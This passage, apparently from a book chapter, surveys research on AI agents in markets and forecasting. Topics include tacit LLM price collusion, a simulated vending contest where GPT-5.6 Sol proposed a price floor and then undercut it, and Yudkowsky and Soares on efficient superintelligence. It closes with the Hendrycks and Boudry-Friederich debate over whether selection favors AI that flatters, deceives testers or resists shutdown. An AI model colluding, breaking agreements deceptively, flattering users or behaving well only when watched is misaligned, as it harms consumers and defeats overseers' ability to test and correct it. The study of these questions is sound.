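Language models are already trained, so they avoid the long period of random prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They instructed each model in ordinary language to maximize its firm's long-term profit. They gave it past prices and its own sales, but did not tell it the demand formula or that its rival was a program, and the two models could not exchange messages.

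Pairs of models quickly reached prices well above the one-shot level, and small changes in the instructions affected how high prices went. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase the quantity sold. Prices were higher with the first version, and profits came close to those of a monopolist.

In their written reasoning, the models mentioned avoiding a price war more often under the first version. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted a run from an earlier point and replaced the model's notes with notes from another run that recommended avoiding price wars. The model then charged substantially more. This is better evidence than the notes alone, since a model's stated reasons may not drive its choices. The main results also held when the two firms used different pricing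 programs, and with a later model, GPT-5.2.

More capable traders may therefore make this kind of market less competitive. Fish and colleagues cite a similar finding that managers with higher cognitive skills prefer to keep prices high, while those with lower skills undercut more and earn less. The rules of a double auction make traders' intelligence nearly irrelevant to efficiency, but when two sellers see each other's prices every period, intelligence can help them avoid the competition that a forecaster assumed.

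Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing the customers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms run by language models with memory of past periods came to specialize in different goods, again without sending messages.

Models can reach agreements more easily when they can message each other, though the agreements may not last. In the forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could send each other messages. Every model tested used the messages to negotiate price floors. Smith's students could communicate only by calling out bids and asks, so this experiment differs from his in its trading rules as well as its traders.

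A price agreement soon broke down in a 2026 competition run by Andon Labs, which tests AI systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each managed a simulated vending machine on the same street for a year and could email each other under pseudonyms. They paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

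The cut cost it a cent per bottle and could attract most of the customers, which is the usual reason cartel members undercut each other. But it did not win the competition. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. Andon Labs did not put people in the same competition. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 a year, but that figure is for a different test, in which a single model runs the business, so the two are not comparable.

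### Informed traders who hold back

In a financial market, trading too little on private information is the equivalent of keeping prices high. Suppose a few speculators learn that a share is worth more than its price. If they all buy heavily, the price soon rises to reflect what they know, leaving little profit. They each earn more if they all buy cautiously, because the price then stays too low for longer.

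Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators using programs that learn from their profits. Without communicating, the programs came to earn more than they would have under competition. In a 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues attribute these higher profits to two mechanisms.

When the market has little noise trading and many investors who ignore information about the asset's value, the programs use price triggers. They trade cautiously until the price moves enough to suggest that a rival has traded heavily, and then they trade heavily too. This threat of retaliation works only if the programs can detect heavy trading from the price, so it fails when there is too much noise trading.

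Under other conditions, the programs drop good strategies after bad luck. Suppose heavy trading earns 10 on average, but chance adds or subtracts 30, while cautious trading reliably earns 6. A program that scores heavy trading at 10 and gives each new result a weight of one half lowers the score to −5 after one bad result. It then switches to cautious trading and, unless it sometimes tries other strategies, never corrects the low score. Good luck does no lasting harm, because the program keeps trading heavily and later results correct the score. Bad luck therefore gradually eliminates the strategies that would have made prices more accurate.

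Arbitrageurs in Shleifer and Vishny's model fail to correct prices because they run out of money, whereas the simulated AI traders have the money and information but do not use them fully. An earlier version of the paper warns that prices can become less informative and trading more costly as a result. The evidence about AI traders comes from simulations, so it does not show how much trading on actual exchanges works this way.

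Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling behavior "collusion" when it involves no agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair point about law and blame, and *Learning to Charge More* notes that coordination without communication is generally lawful. But the choice of word does not affect the forecast, because a price that reflects less information is less accurate either way.

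### Language models in auctions and bubbles

*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* reports that early language models, unlike people, failed to reach competitive equilibrium. Smith's students had reached it without much trouble in the same kind of market.

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a double auction for a share with an expected dividend of 1.40 dollars per round, while cash earned 5%. The share's fundamental value was therefore 1.40/0.05 = 28 dollars. The eight traders were copies of GPT-4o with different instructions. Two acted as ordinary investors, two as optimists, two as speculators and two as market makers, who offer to both buy and sell.

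The share price rose toward 28 dollars over 15 rounds when it started at 14, but stayed far too high when it started at 56. Traders could not sell short, a restriction that had also kept prices too high in human experiments, and the two optimists also pushed the price up. Lopez-Lira did not repeat the experiment with human traders for comparison. Results may also vary between runs, since a sample prompt in the paper shows a share price that fell from 56 to 28 dollars in a single round.

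The language models followed their instructions even when doing so lost them money. Forecasts of market efficiency assume that traders avoid losses, but whether a language model does may depend on its owner's prompt.

In *LLM Trading* (2025), Henning, Ojha and colleagues compared models with people in a market designed to produce bubbles. Each trader started with 4 shares and 100 units of cash. In each of 30 periods, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. Each share was worth 14 at the end, and its fundamental value was therefore 14 throughout. Interest alone would roughly quadruple a trader's cash, and plentiful cash tends to encourage bubbles. Most markets consisted of 20 copies of one model. The table shows the typical distance between the price and 14, measured as root mean squared error.

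| Traders | Typical distance from fundamental value |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| All six models together | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| People (average price in 19 markets) | 20.7 |

Every model kept prices closer to fundamental value than people did. Even so, the Grok-2 market had a bubble and a crash, and in the GPT-3.5 market the price kept rising without a crash. In the Gemini 1.5 Pro market, prices were well below the fundamental value of 14 for a while, which did not happen in any of the human markets.

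These results may overstate the models' ability. Dividing the average dividend by the interest rate is a textbook exercise, and economists have published many papers about this type of market, so the models may have recognized the setup. A real share has no such formula with known inputs. All six models are also at least a generation old, and they differed so much from one another that it is risky to extend the results to current models.

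Textbooks help language models less in the forecasting experiment, in which people predict a price that depends on their predictions. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, ran it with language models in place of people. If the models could remember the last three periods and gave sufficiently varied answers, they reproduced the main human result, that prices settled near equilibrium when high forecasts lowered the price but not when they raised it. The models' forecasts still differed from each other less than people's did.

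### Copies of the same model

Henning and colleagues also found that language models' trading strategies varied less than people's. This matters because many predictions about markets rely on individual mistakes canceling out. If each of n traders makes an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their average error is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

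| Correlation between errors | 20 traders | 10,000 traders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22σ | 0.01σ |
| 0.2 | 0.49σ | 0.45σ |
| 0.5 | 0.72σ | 0.71σ |
| 0.9 | 0.95σ | 0.95σ |

A group of 10,000 traders is far more accurate than a group of 20 if their errors are independent, but only slightly more accurate if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. People's errors are correlated too, but those of copies of one model are probably more so, because the copies have the same training and may receive nearly the same prompt.

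Shared errors also disable the other mechanisms that correct prices. In the market of Gemini 1.5 Pro traders, anyone who valued the share at 14 could have made money by buying it below that, but too few of the 20 copies did so at first. Wealth cannot shift from bad forecasters to good ones if all traders make the same forecast. And when high forecasts raise the price, a shared overestimate becomes partly correct.

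Mixing models helps somewhat. Henning and colleagues ran three markets with four copies of each of the six models. The mean squared error in these markets was 5.9, compared with an average of 9.0 when each model traded only with copies of itself, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did better on their own. Two of the mixed markets stayed near fundamental value and the third had a bubble. With results this varied, three runs are too few to tell how reliable the benefit is.

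Mixing different models does not help when they share the same bias. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes an example in a simulated market where language models shop for customers and negotiate with models that represent businesses. Under ideal search conditions, the best models came close to maximizing customers' gains. But every model tested strongly favored the first offer it received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a better offer.

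The customers' budgets limited what the models could buy, as in any market, so a forecaster could still predict that higher prices would reduce purchases, but she could not assume that the best offers would win. If most customers used such models, businesses would profit more from answering quickly than from lowering prices or improving quality, and competition between businesses would strengthen the effect of the models' bias.

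## Efficient markets as a model of a superior intelligence

A business that knows shopping models favor the first offer can predict their mistakes and profit from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that nobody could predict and exploit the mistakes of a sufficiently superior intelligence in this way. He compares such an intelligence to the price of a heavily traded share. The price is often wrong, but hardly anyone can tell in advance whether it is too high or too low, because traders who could tell would have bought or sold until the error was gone.

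He and Nate Soares explain the comparison in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose extremely advanced aliens estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Their estimate will not be exact, but it would be odd to expect it to be 10% too low on the grounds that hydrogen atoms are light and the aliens might overlook this. Anyone who thinks of that point should assume the aliens have thought of it too.

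### Errors that average zero

Yudkowsky and Soares call a forecaster epistemically efficient, relative to an observer and within a domain, if the observer cannot predict any of the ways in which the forecaster is mistaken. If F is the forecast and X is the true value, this means that

E(X − F) = 0,

where E is the average over everything the observer considers possible, given all she knows, including the forecast. Once she has heard the forecast, it is also her own best estimate.

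An efficient forecast can be very inaccurate. Suppose a share costs 100 dollars and will soon either double to 200 or halve to 50. If the chance of doubling is one third, the average outcome is 200/3 + 2 × 50/3 = 100 dollars. The current price will differ from the actual outcome by at least 50 dollars, yet an observer who knows only these odds cannot expect to gain by buying or selling. The price will probably fall, but the possible rise is large enough to offset this on average. If doubling and halving were equally likely, the average would be 125 dollars, and a price of 100 would be inefficient relative to anyone who knew this.

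A price can be efficient relative to one observer but not another, such as a director who knows a takeover bid is coming. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred to call the efficient market hypothesis the "inexploitable prices hypothesis", because people tend to hear "efficient" as a claim that markets are wise or just.

### A better move than the engine's

A share price is only a forecast, so the market comparison is little help in judging how well an intelligence would act. Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to illustrate this. A player is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if the observer cannot predict any way in which the player falls short of its goals. If a move by the former world champion Magnus Carlsen looks bad to an amateur, she should look for what she has missed.

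An agent must be much better than an observer to be efficient relative to that observer. Suppose a club player recognizes every real blunder but also mistakes 5% of sound moves for blunders. When she thinks she has spotted a blunder, she is right about half the time against an opponent who blunders once in 20 moves, but only about 0.2% of the time against an engine that blunders once in 10,000. She should therefore trust her criticism of the first opponent far more than her criticism of the engine, although her skill is the same in both games. Carlsen is efficient relative to her but not relative to the chess engine Stockfish, which can reliably spot his mistakes.

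This reasoning rules out forecasts in which a very capable agent overlooks something the forecaster can see. In the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, an AI tries to exterminate humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. In December 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares asked GPT-4o for more effective methods, and it gave a long list. They conclude that a dangerous AI would not choose a plan that much of the audience could improve on.

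An efficient agent can still lose. Carlsen would probably beat an amateur after giving up a rook, but with a large enough handicap he would lose, even while playing better moves than she could suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people facing a hostile superintelligence should not expect to find a winning move. That conclusion depends on the resources each side starts with as well as on the superintelligence's efficiency.

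### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asked what people mean when they call Garry Kasparov a better player than an ordinary grandmaster, even though they cannot predict his moves. He argued that they expect the game to end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won. Similarly, a visitor to a strange city cannot predict where a friend will turn on the way to the airport, but she can be confident that they will get there if she knows that the friend wants to reach it and can find the way.

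Yudkowsky later called this combination of uncertainty about actions and confidence about results *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write convincingly about a character much more intelligent than himself. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as it did by making those moves.

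Suppose a chess player assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. She has the same expectations about each program's next move, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has some hope of beating RandomBlue. If she typically gives 30% to the move Deep Blue prefers, RandomBlue will play a different move about 28 times in 40. A surprising move suggests that she underestimated it if Deep Blue played it, but not if RandomBlue did, because RandomBlue chooses at random. To work out the difference in results from the probabilities alone, she would have to calculate how every possible game would continue.

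Commenters on the 2008 essay doubted that any of this was special to intelligence. One said that a pinball follows an unpredictable path but always ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that the odds of each bounce are enough to derive where the ball ends up, whereas forecasting Kasparov's game requires knowing that he wants to win. A third compared Kasparov to a thermostat, since someone who sets it to 20 degrees can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The thermostat comparison seems right, and it makes the method more widely useful, because the method then applies to any system that reliably corrects deviations from a target.

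The method also requires knowing the AI's goal. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that highly capable minds with the same information will make similar predictions, because there is only one reality to check them against. But such minds can pursue completely different goals. Someone who knows only that an AI is efficient can predict that it will not waste an easy opportunity to get what it wants, but cannot tell what it wants.

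In very simple settings, the moves themselves become predictable. A perfect tic-tac-toe player rarely surprises an adult who also knows how to play perfectly. Yudkowsky therefore limits Vingean uncertainty to domains where it is possible to play better than the observer.

### A reasoner built as a market

Scott Garrabrant, Soares and three colleagues modeled a reasoner on a market in *Logical Induction* (2016). They wanted a program to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone had proved or disproved them. Ordinary probability theory offers little help because it gives every theorem a probability of 1 from the start, however hard it is to prove.

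"Logical Induction" describes a program that posts prices for contracts, each of which pays a dollar if a given statement is true. The program treats each price as a probability, and every day it receives a few more proven facts and updates its prices. The traders are imaginary. Each is a program that runs reasonably fast (in polynomial time) and whose orders change continuously with the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The pricing program is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits its market.

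For example, suppose each contract pays 1 dollar if some very distant digit of π is a 7, and that these digits look random to every fast program. About 10% of the contracts pay out. If the market always charged 5 cents, a trader could buy a contract, wait for it to settle and buy another, gaining 5 cents each time on average. The trader would make about 500 dollars after 10,000 contracts, and the gains would grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore cannot charge 5 cents forever, and its prices for these contracts approach 10 cents.

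Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program with this property exists by describing one. It works through these steps:

1. List all the fast traders, adding new ones each day.
2. Give each a limited budget, so that the total they could lose is finite.
3. Combine their orders into those of one large trader.
4. Search for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing that day, whichever statements turn out to be true.

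Step 4 uses a fixed-point theorem to guarantee that such prices exist, much as Arrow and Debreu's proof of equilibrium does. Garrabrant and colleagues also showed that the price of each statement settles over time and the final prices are consistent with each other. If a fast program can write out an endless list of theorems, the inductor's prices for them approach one dollar, even if the proofs take far longer to find.

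All these guarantees hold only in the limit. If somebody replaced the prices on the first million days with nonsense, the program would still count as a logical inductor, because any trader could make only a finite profit from those days. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a reasonable price on any particular day. The prices are also efficient only relative to fast traders, so a trader with much more computing time might still find errors to exploit. The program itself is far too slow to run in practice.

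### Who corrects a single mind?

Logical induction shows that one program can resist exploitation as a market does, but it does so by simulating every trader who might exploit it. Other minds lack such a set of traders. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky himself attributes the accuracy of share prices to conditions that most institutions lack. Thousands of able people look for errors and quickly learn whether they were right. Anyone who finds an error can make money by correcting it, and nobody can veto the correction.

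Yudkowsky's contrasting example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money and so holding back the economy. Share prices already reflected the bad policy, so an investor who understood it could not profit by betting against Japanese shares. Such a bet would not have changed the policy either, because only the bank's governors could do that, and they earned no bonus if the economy grew. He notes that real growth rose to 2.3% after the bank changed course under new leadership. One episode is weak evidence about monetary policy, but his point about incentives does not depend on it.

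In this respect, a single AI system resembles the Bank of Japan more than the stock market. If it makes a mistake, outsiders who notice cannot automatically correct it and get paid for doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superintelligence does not need outsiders, because it can think of any objection that they can. This is plausible for an agent that is better than people at every kind of reasoning and wants to be accurate. But an agent that can find an error may have little reason to look for it if the error doesn't affect its goals.

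Training corrects some errors. Developers commonly score a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. A market of Kelly bettors almost matches its best investor on the same measure. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time. A model that assigns it a probability of 80% averages −0.50 on this score, while one that assigns 90% averages −0.54, so training pushes the second model toward 80%. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training with more data and computing power to remove many remaining mistakes. However, training can directly correct only predictions that somebody can check. It helps less with questions whose answers nobody knows yet, or that differ greatly from those in the training data.

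### The cost of finding errors

Even a market full of competitors leaves some pricing errors uncorrected. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices cannot reflect all information when information is costly. If a share's price already reflected everything that research could uncover, nobody would pay for the research, and the price then could not reflect its results.

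In their model, investors can pay a cost c for information about an asset's return, or just look at the price. Random changes in supply keep the price from revealing everything the informed investors know. More investors buy the information until doing so is no better than going without it. As long as some buy it and others do not,

variance given the price/variance given the information = e^(2ac),

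where each variance measures how uncertain an investor still is about the return, and a is her aversion to risk. If a is 0.01 per dollar and the information costs 10 dollars, the ratio is e^0.2, or 1.22. Investors who see only the price therefore face 22% more variance than those who paid. The ratio falls to 1 only as the information becomes free. The amount of noise in supply does not appear in the formula, because more noise makes information more valuable, and enough additional investors buy it to make the price as informative as before.

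Yudkowsky accepts a similar limit when he writes in *Inadequacy and Modesty* that a liquid market should be "just exploitable enough" to pay competent professionals what they could earn elsewhere. A price can therefore be efficient relative to an amateur even though specialists make a living from its errors. Similarly, a superintelligence would leave some errors uncorrected because the thinking and data gathering needed to find them would take more computing time than the corrections were worth. A person could still predict one of these errors if she already had the relevant information, such as what is in her own cellar.

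*Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million contracts and questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, where people bet on events or forecast them. Overall, events with a forecast probability of p% happened about p% of the time, though the study found systematic errors in some important areas.

This property, called calibration, is weaker than efficiency. It only means that someone who knows nothing except the forecast cannot improve on it. A forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated in a town where it rains on 30% of days, but anyone who can see dark clouds can predict her errors.

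More knowledgeable observers can sometimes predict outcomes better than a market does. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared Polymarket's prices on the day before the American midterm elections with forecasts from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. On 16 races, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for the market. The Brier score measures squared error, so lower is better. These figures assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided, but the superforecasters had the better score whichever party won there.

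Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and 16 races are a small sample. Much of the superforecasters' lead over the market came from Iowa, where they gave the eventual winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that prediction markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and similar data for most of the midterm race. The markets did better near the end, when the polls were out of date.

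### AI forecasters, people and markets

AI forecasters offer a partial test of the analogy because their predictions can be compared directly with people's. *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say* reports that in October 2025 GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, which continuously compares AI and human forecasts, while superforecasters had a better score of 0.081. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said people were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027.

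Metaculus also runs contests between a team of professionals and a team of the best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's score against the professionals, where zero means a tie.

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
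| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant. However, four of the ten professionals did better than every AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.1, so adding weaker forecasters made the team much less accurate.

Other contests in 2026 gave similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment had objected in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that earlier claims of parity relied on questions about data series, where AI has the largest advantage. By July, one system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms, which more often concern one-off events. But the superforecasters'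 predictions dated from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the different questions. On September 5, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

AI systems have also made money from errors in market prices. A developer at the start-up Preseen turned 35 dollars into 1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another company, FutureSearch, gained 6% on 100,000 dollars between June and September. Such reports overrepresent successes, since people whose programs lost money are less likely to talk about it. Scott Alexander, who met the Preseen developer, writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the developer did not expect to repeat his success, because his program had already made the easiest profits and others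 were now competing for the rest. His profits show that some of Kalshi's prices were inefficient relative to his program, but such inefficiencies disappear as traders exploit them.

None of these results shows that AI forecasters are efficient relative to people. Suppose an AI predicts that a company will sell 40,000 cars, an equally accurate person predicts 60,000, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The best estimate is then 50,000, so an observer who knows both can predict that the AI's forecast is 10,000 too low.

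The person's forecast becomes useless only when the AI is sufficiently better. Let s be the typical size of the AI's errors, t that of the person's errors, and ρ the correlation between them. In the most accurate weighted average of the two forecasts, the person's weight is proportional to s² − ρst. It is zero when

s = ρt.

If the correlation is 0.5, the AI's errors must be half the size of the person's, but if it is 0.9, they need to be only 10% smaller. When both forecasters miss mainly because of unforeseeable events, their errors are highly correlated, so a small advantage can be enough.

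Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Alexander quotes, expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because people are already close to the limit set by chance. Some evidence suggests that even simple methods can get close to such a limit. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a study in which prediction markets forecast films' takings only 6% better than a model based on the number of screens showing each film and the number of Google searches for it, though these two numbers are already enough to distinguish a blockbuster from an obscure film. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI could still become efficient relative to people, but that would give it little practical advantage in forecasting elections.

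Alexander expects the next year or two to show whether AI forecasters level off near the best human forecasters or move well past them. For now, observers can still identify some of the AI systems' weaknesses. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, reports that these systems sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much and miss connections that other forecasters would make. People have these faults too, and the author thinks the faults matter less than AI's ability to do a week's research in half an hour.

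Errors in today's systems do not necessarily refute the analogy, since it concerns a superintelligence. But a system may reach efficiency in one domain long before another. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best people on such questions. Someone who defers to an AI's forecast of who will win an election may therefore have good reason to question its forecast of what the winner's policies will do.

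## Whether competition predicts the traits of AI systems

A forecaster who knows only that an AI system is highly capable does not know what it will try to do. Several writers have tried to predict this with a selection argument, inferring the traits of survivors from what a competitive environment rewards. Alchian used one to predict that an industry would employ less labor after a wage rise, whatever its managers intended. Writers on AI have used the same kind of argument to predict that, regardless of developers' intentions, AI systems will come to flatter, deceive and resist shutdown.

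In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined minds that can copy and modify themselves. Some spend part of their time on art, friendship and play, while others only earn resources and make more copies. If nothing limits the competition, the minds that only work could eventually replace the rest, even if hardly anyone wants this. Bostrom presented this as a possibility, and argued that in some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent it, by changing which minds have an evolutionary advantage.

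Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, applied the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) to AI systems that companies and armies are likely to build. He considered the bad outcome probable.

### From variation to selfishness

Hendrycks starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

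1. Variation: individuals differ from each other.
2. Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems seem to meet all three conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks expects many systems rather than one, because companies, armies and private users want different things. For example, one company may tell its agents never to break the law, while another tells them only to avoid getting caught. Traits carry over because developers reuse code, data and designs from earlier systems and imitate their rivals' successes. Customers also adopt some systems more than others.

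It is easy to accept that AI systems meet these conditions, but web browsers and car designs meet them too. The alarming conclusion also depends on which traits spread. Hendrycks expects both usefulness and the appearance of usefulness to spread. If people reward answers they agree with, a system can do well by telling them what they want to hear, which AI researchers call sycophancy. A system deeply involved in a company's daily work is harder to switch off. An agent with more money and influence can achieve more for its owner, and one willing to break the law has more options. Companies that stop to check their agents' work lose ground to companies that don't.

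Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they help a system's information spread at people's expense, even if the system intends nothing. This broad definition includes software that puts people out of work. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also applies it to an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. A forecast that systems like these will spread is much easier to defend than a forecast that AI systems will try to seize power.

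As evidence that competition already erodes safety, Hendrycks compares Deep Blue, whose rules programmers could read, with the deep learning systems that replaced programs like it. The newer systems learn from data and perform better, but they are much harder to understand. Developers evidently gave up understandability, a valuable safety property, for performance. The comparison supports the claim that competition can override safety, but it provides little evidence about whether competition favors deception.

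Competition could also harm people without giving AI systems any bad traits. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI does the work more cheaply, organizations that use it will outcompete the rest, and ordinary people will lose much of their influence. In this account, selection acts on organizations, and even a perfectly obedient AI can speed up this loss of influence.

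### Breeders and wild animals

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks draws his conclusion from a narrower kind of natural selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Wild animals that look after themselves tend to leave more offspring. But breeders who wanted obedient dogs killed the ones that attacked them, or kept them from breeding. Other breeders wanted fighting dogs and selected for aggression. Lewontin's conditions hold in all these cases, so a forecaster cannot infer from them which traits to expect.

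Developers decide which AI systems to copy, release or abandon, much as breeders do. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Developers also borrow ideas from rivals and redesign systems in large steps, with some understanding of what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition between developers will not necessarily produce selfish systems as long as people reward docility.

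Hendrycks had anticipated this reply and argued that developers choose under pressure, so a company that removes a harmful but profitable trait may lose customers to one that keeps it. On this view, it makes little difference whether a person or nature selects the traits.

Boudry and Friederich respond with the examples of airliners and nuclear reactors, which became much safer while companies and countries competed to build them. Airlines compete for passengers, who want safe flights. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Regulators also pushed for safety.

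These examples refute the claim that competition always erodes safety. But airline passengers bear the risk of a crash themselves, and crashes are widely reported. Someone who receives flattering advice may enjoy it and never find out that it was bad, and a person misled by a false political post may not be a customer of the company whose model wrote it. Competition therefore gives AI developers less reason to remove these faults than it gave airlines to prevent crashes.

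Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor, and that developers do not understand their systems well. They note that breeders also worked for centuries without understanding genetics, though they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. This comparison offers limited reassurance because developers may never notice that a system is deceptive, whereas a poisonous potato soon makes somebody ill.

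They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would undergo true Darwinian selection if they "went feral", meaning that they copied themselves without human control and competed for computing power and money. This could produce systems that resist being shut down. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish creatures. He considers it better established than the argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will want to preserve itself because survival helps with almost any goal.

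Hendrycks expects that AI generations could eventually pass in minutes, leaving people little time to intervene. Boudry and Friederich reply that systems intelligent enough to redesign themselves would plan the changes instead of leaving them to blind selection. This seems right, but such systems might still plan changes that people would not want. Boudry and Friederich do not claim that human control guarantees safety, since an army that selects its AI weapons for lethality is still a breeder in their sense.

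### Reward and correction

How much developers can do against a trait that customers reward depends on two rates, which the Price equation separates. The geneticist George Price published it in 1970, and Hendrycks cites it to show that natural selection does not require genes. In words, the change in a population's average trait equals the effect of some members spreading faster than others, plus the effect of the trait changing as it passes to successors. In symbols,

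Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄,

where z is a system's trait, w is its fitness (how much it spreads), w̄ is average fitness, and Δz is the difference between a system's trait and its successors'. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if systems with more of the trait spread faster, and E is the average over all systems.

Suppose z is 1 for AI systems that flatter their users and 0 for those that don't, so z̄ is the flattering systems' share of the market. They start with half of it and grow 10% faster than the others each round. The first term is then 0.025/1.05, or 0.024. If successors always resemble their predecessors, the second term is zero, so the flattering systems' share rises to 52.4% after one round. After 20 rounds, the ratio of flattering systems to others is 1.1²⁰, or 6.7, which gives them 87% of the market.

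Now suppose developers correct 5% of the flattering systems each round, so that those systems' successors don't flatter. The second term becomes −0.026, which slightly outweighs the reward for flattery. The share of flattering systems falls to 49.8% in the first round and eventually settles at 45%.

| Flattering systems corrected each round | Share after 20 rounds | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
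| None | 87% | 100% |
| 5% | 47% | 45% |
| 10% | 21% | 0% |
| 25% | 1% | 0% |

Customers reward flattery equally in every row. If flattering systems grow faster by a fraction s and developers correct a fraction c of them each round, flattery dies out once c reaches s/(1 + s), which is about 9% here. A forecaster who studied only what customers reward could not tell whether flattery would take over or disappear.

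The Price equation is true by definition, so it cannot settle the dispute by itself. Hendrycks in effect expects the reward for selfish traits to be large and correction to be weak, while Boudry and Friederich expect developers to correct such traits or customers to reject them. Both expectations concern quantities that someone could try to measure.

Correction may also miss the systems that matter most. Suppose some systems flatter obviously and others subtly, and customers like both equally. If developers correct 25% of the obvious flatterers each round but only 2% of the subtle ones, the obvious flatterers die out and the subtle ones settle at 78% of the market. Hendrycks similarly argues that training cannot select against every form of deception, because a system that can detect when developers are testing it can behave well during the tests.

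Boudry and Friederich object that this last argument is close to circular, since a system that hides its selfishness from developers must be selfish already. The example with subtle flatterers avoids the problem, because none of the systems intends to hide anything. But it assumes that subtle flatterers exist and that developers never learn to detect them. Boudry and Friederich note that selection could build up selfishness gradually only if each generation became slightly more selfish and developers never responded.

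### A flattering update

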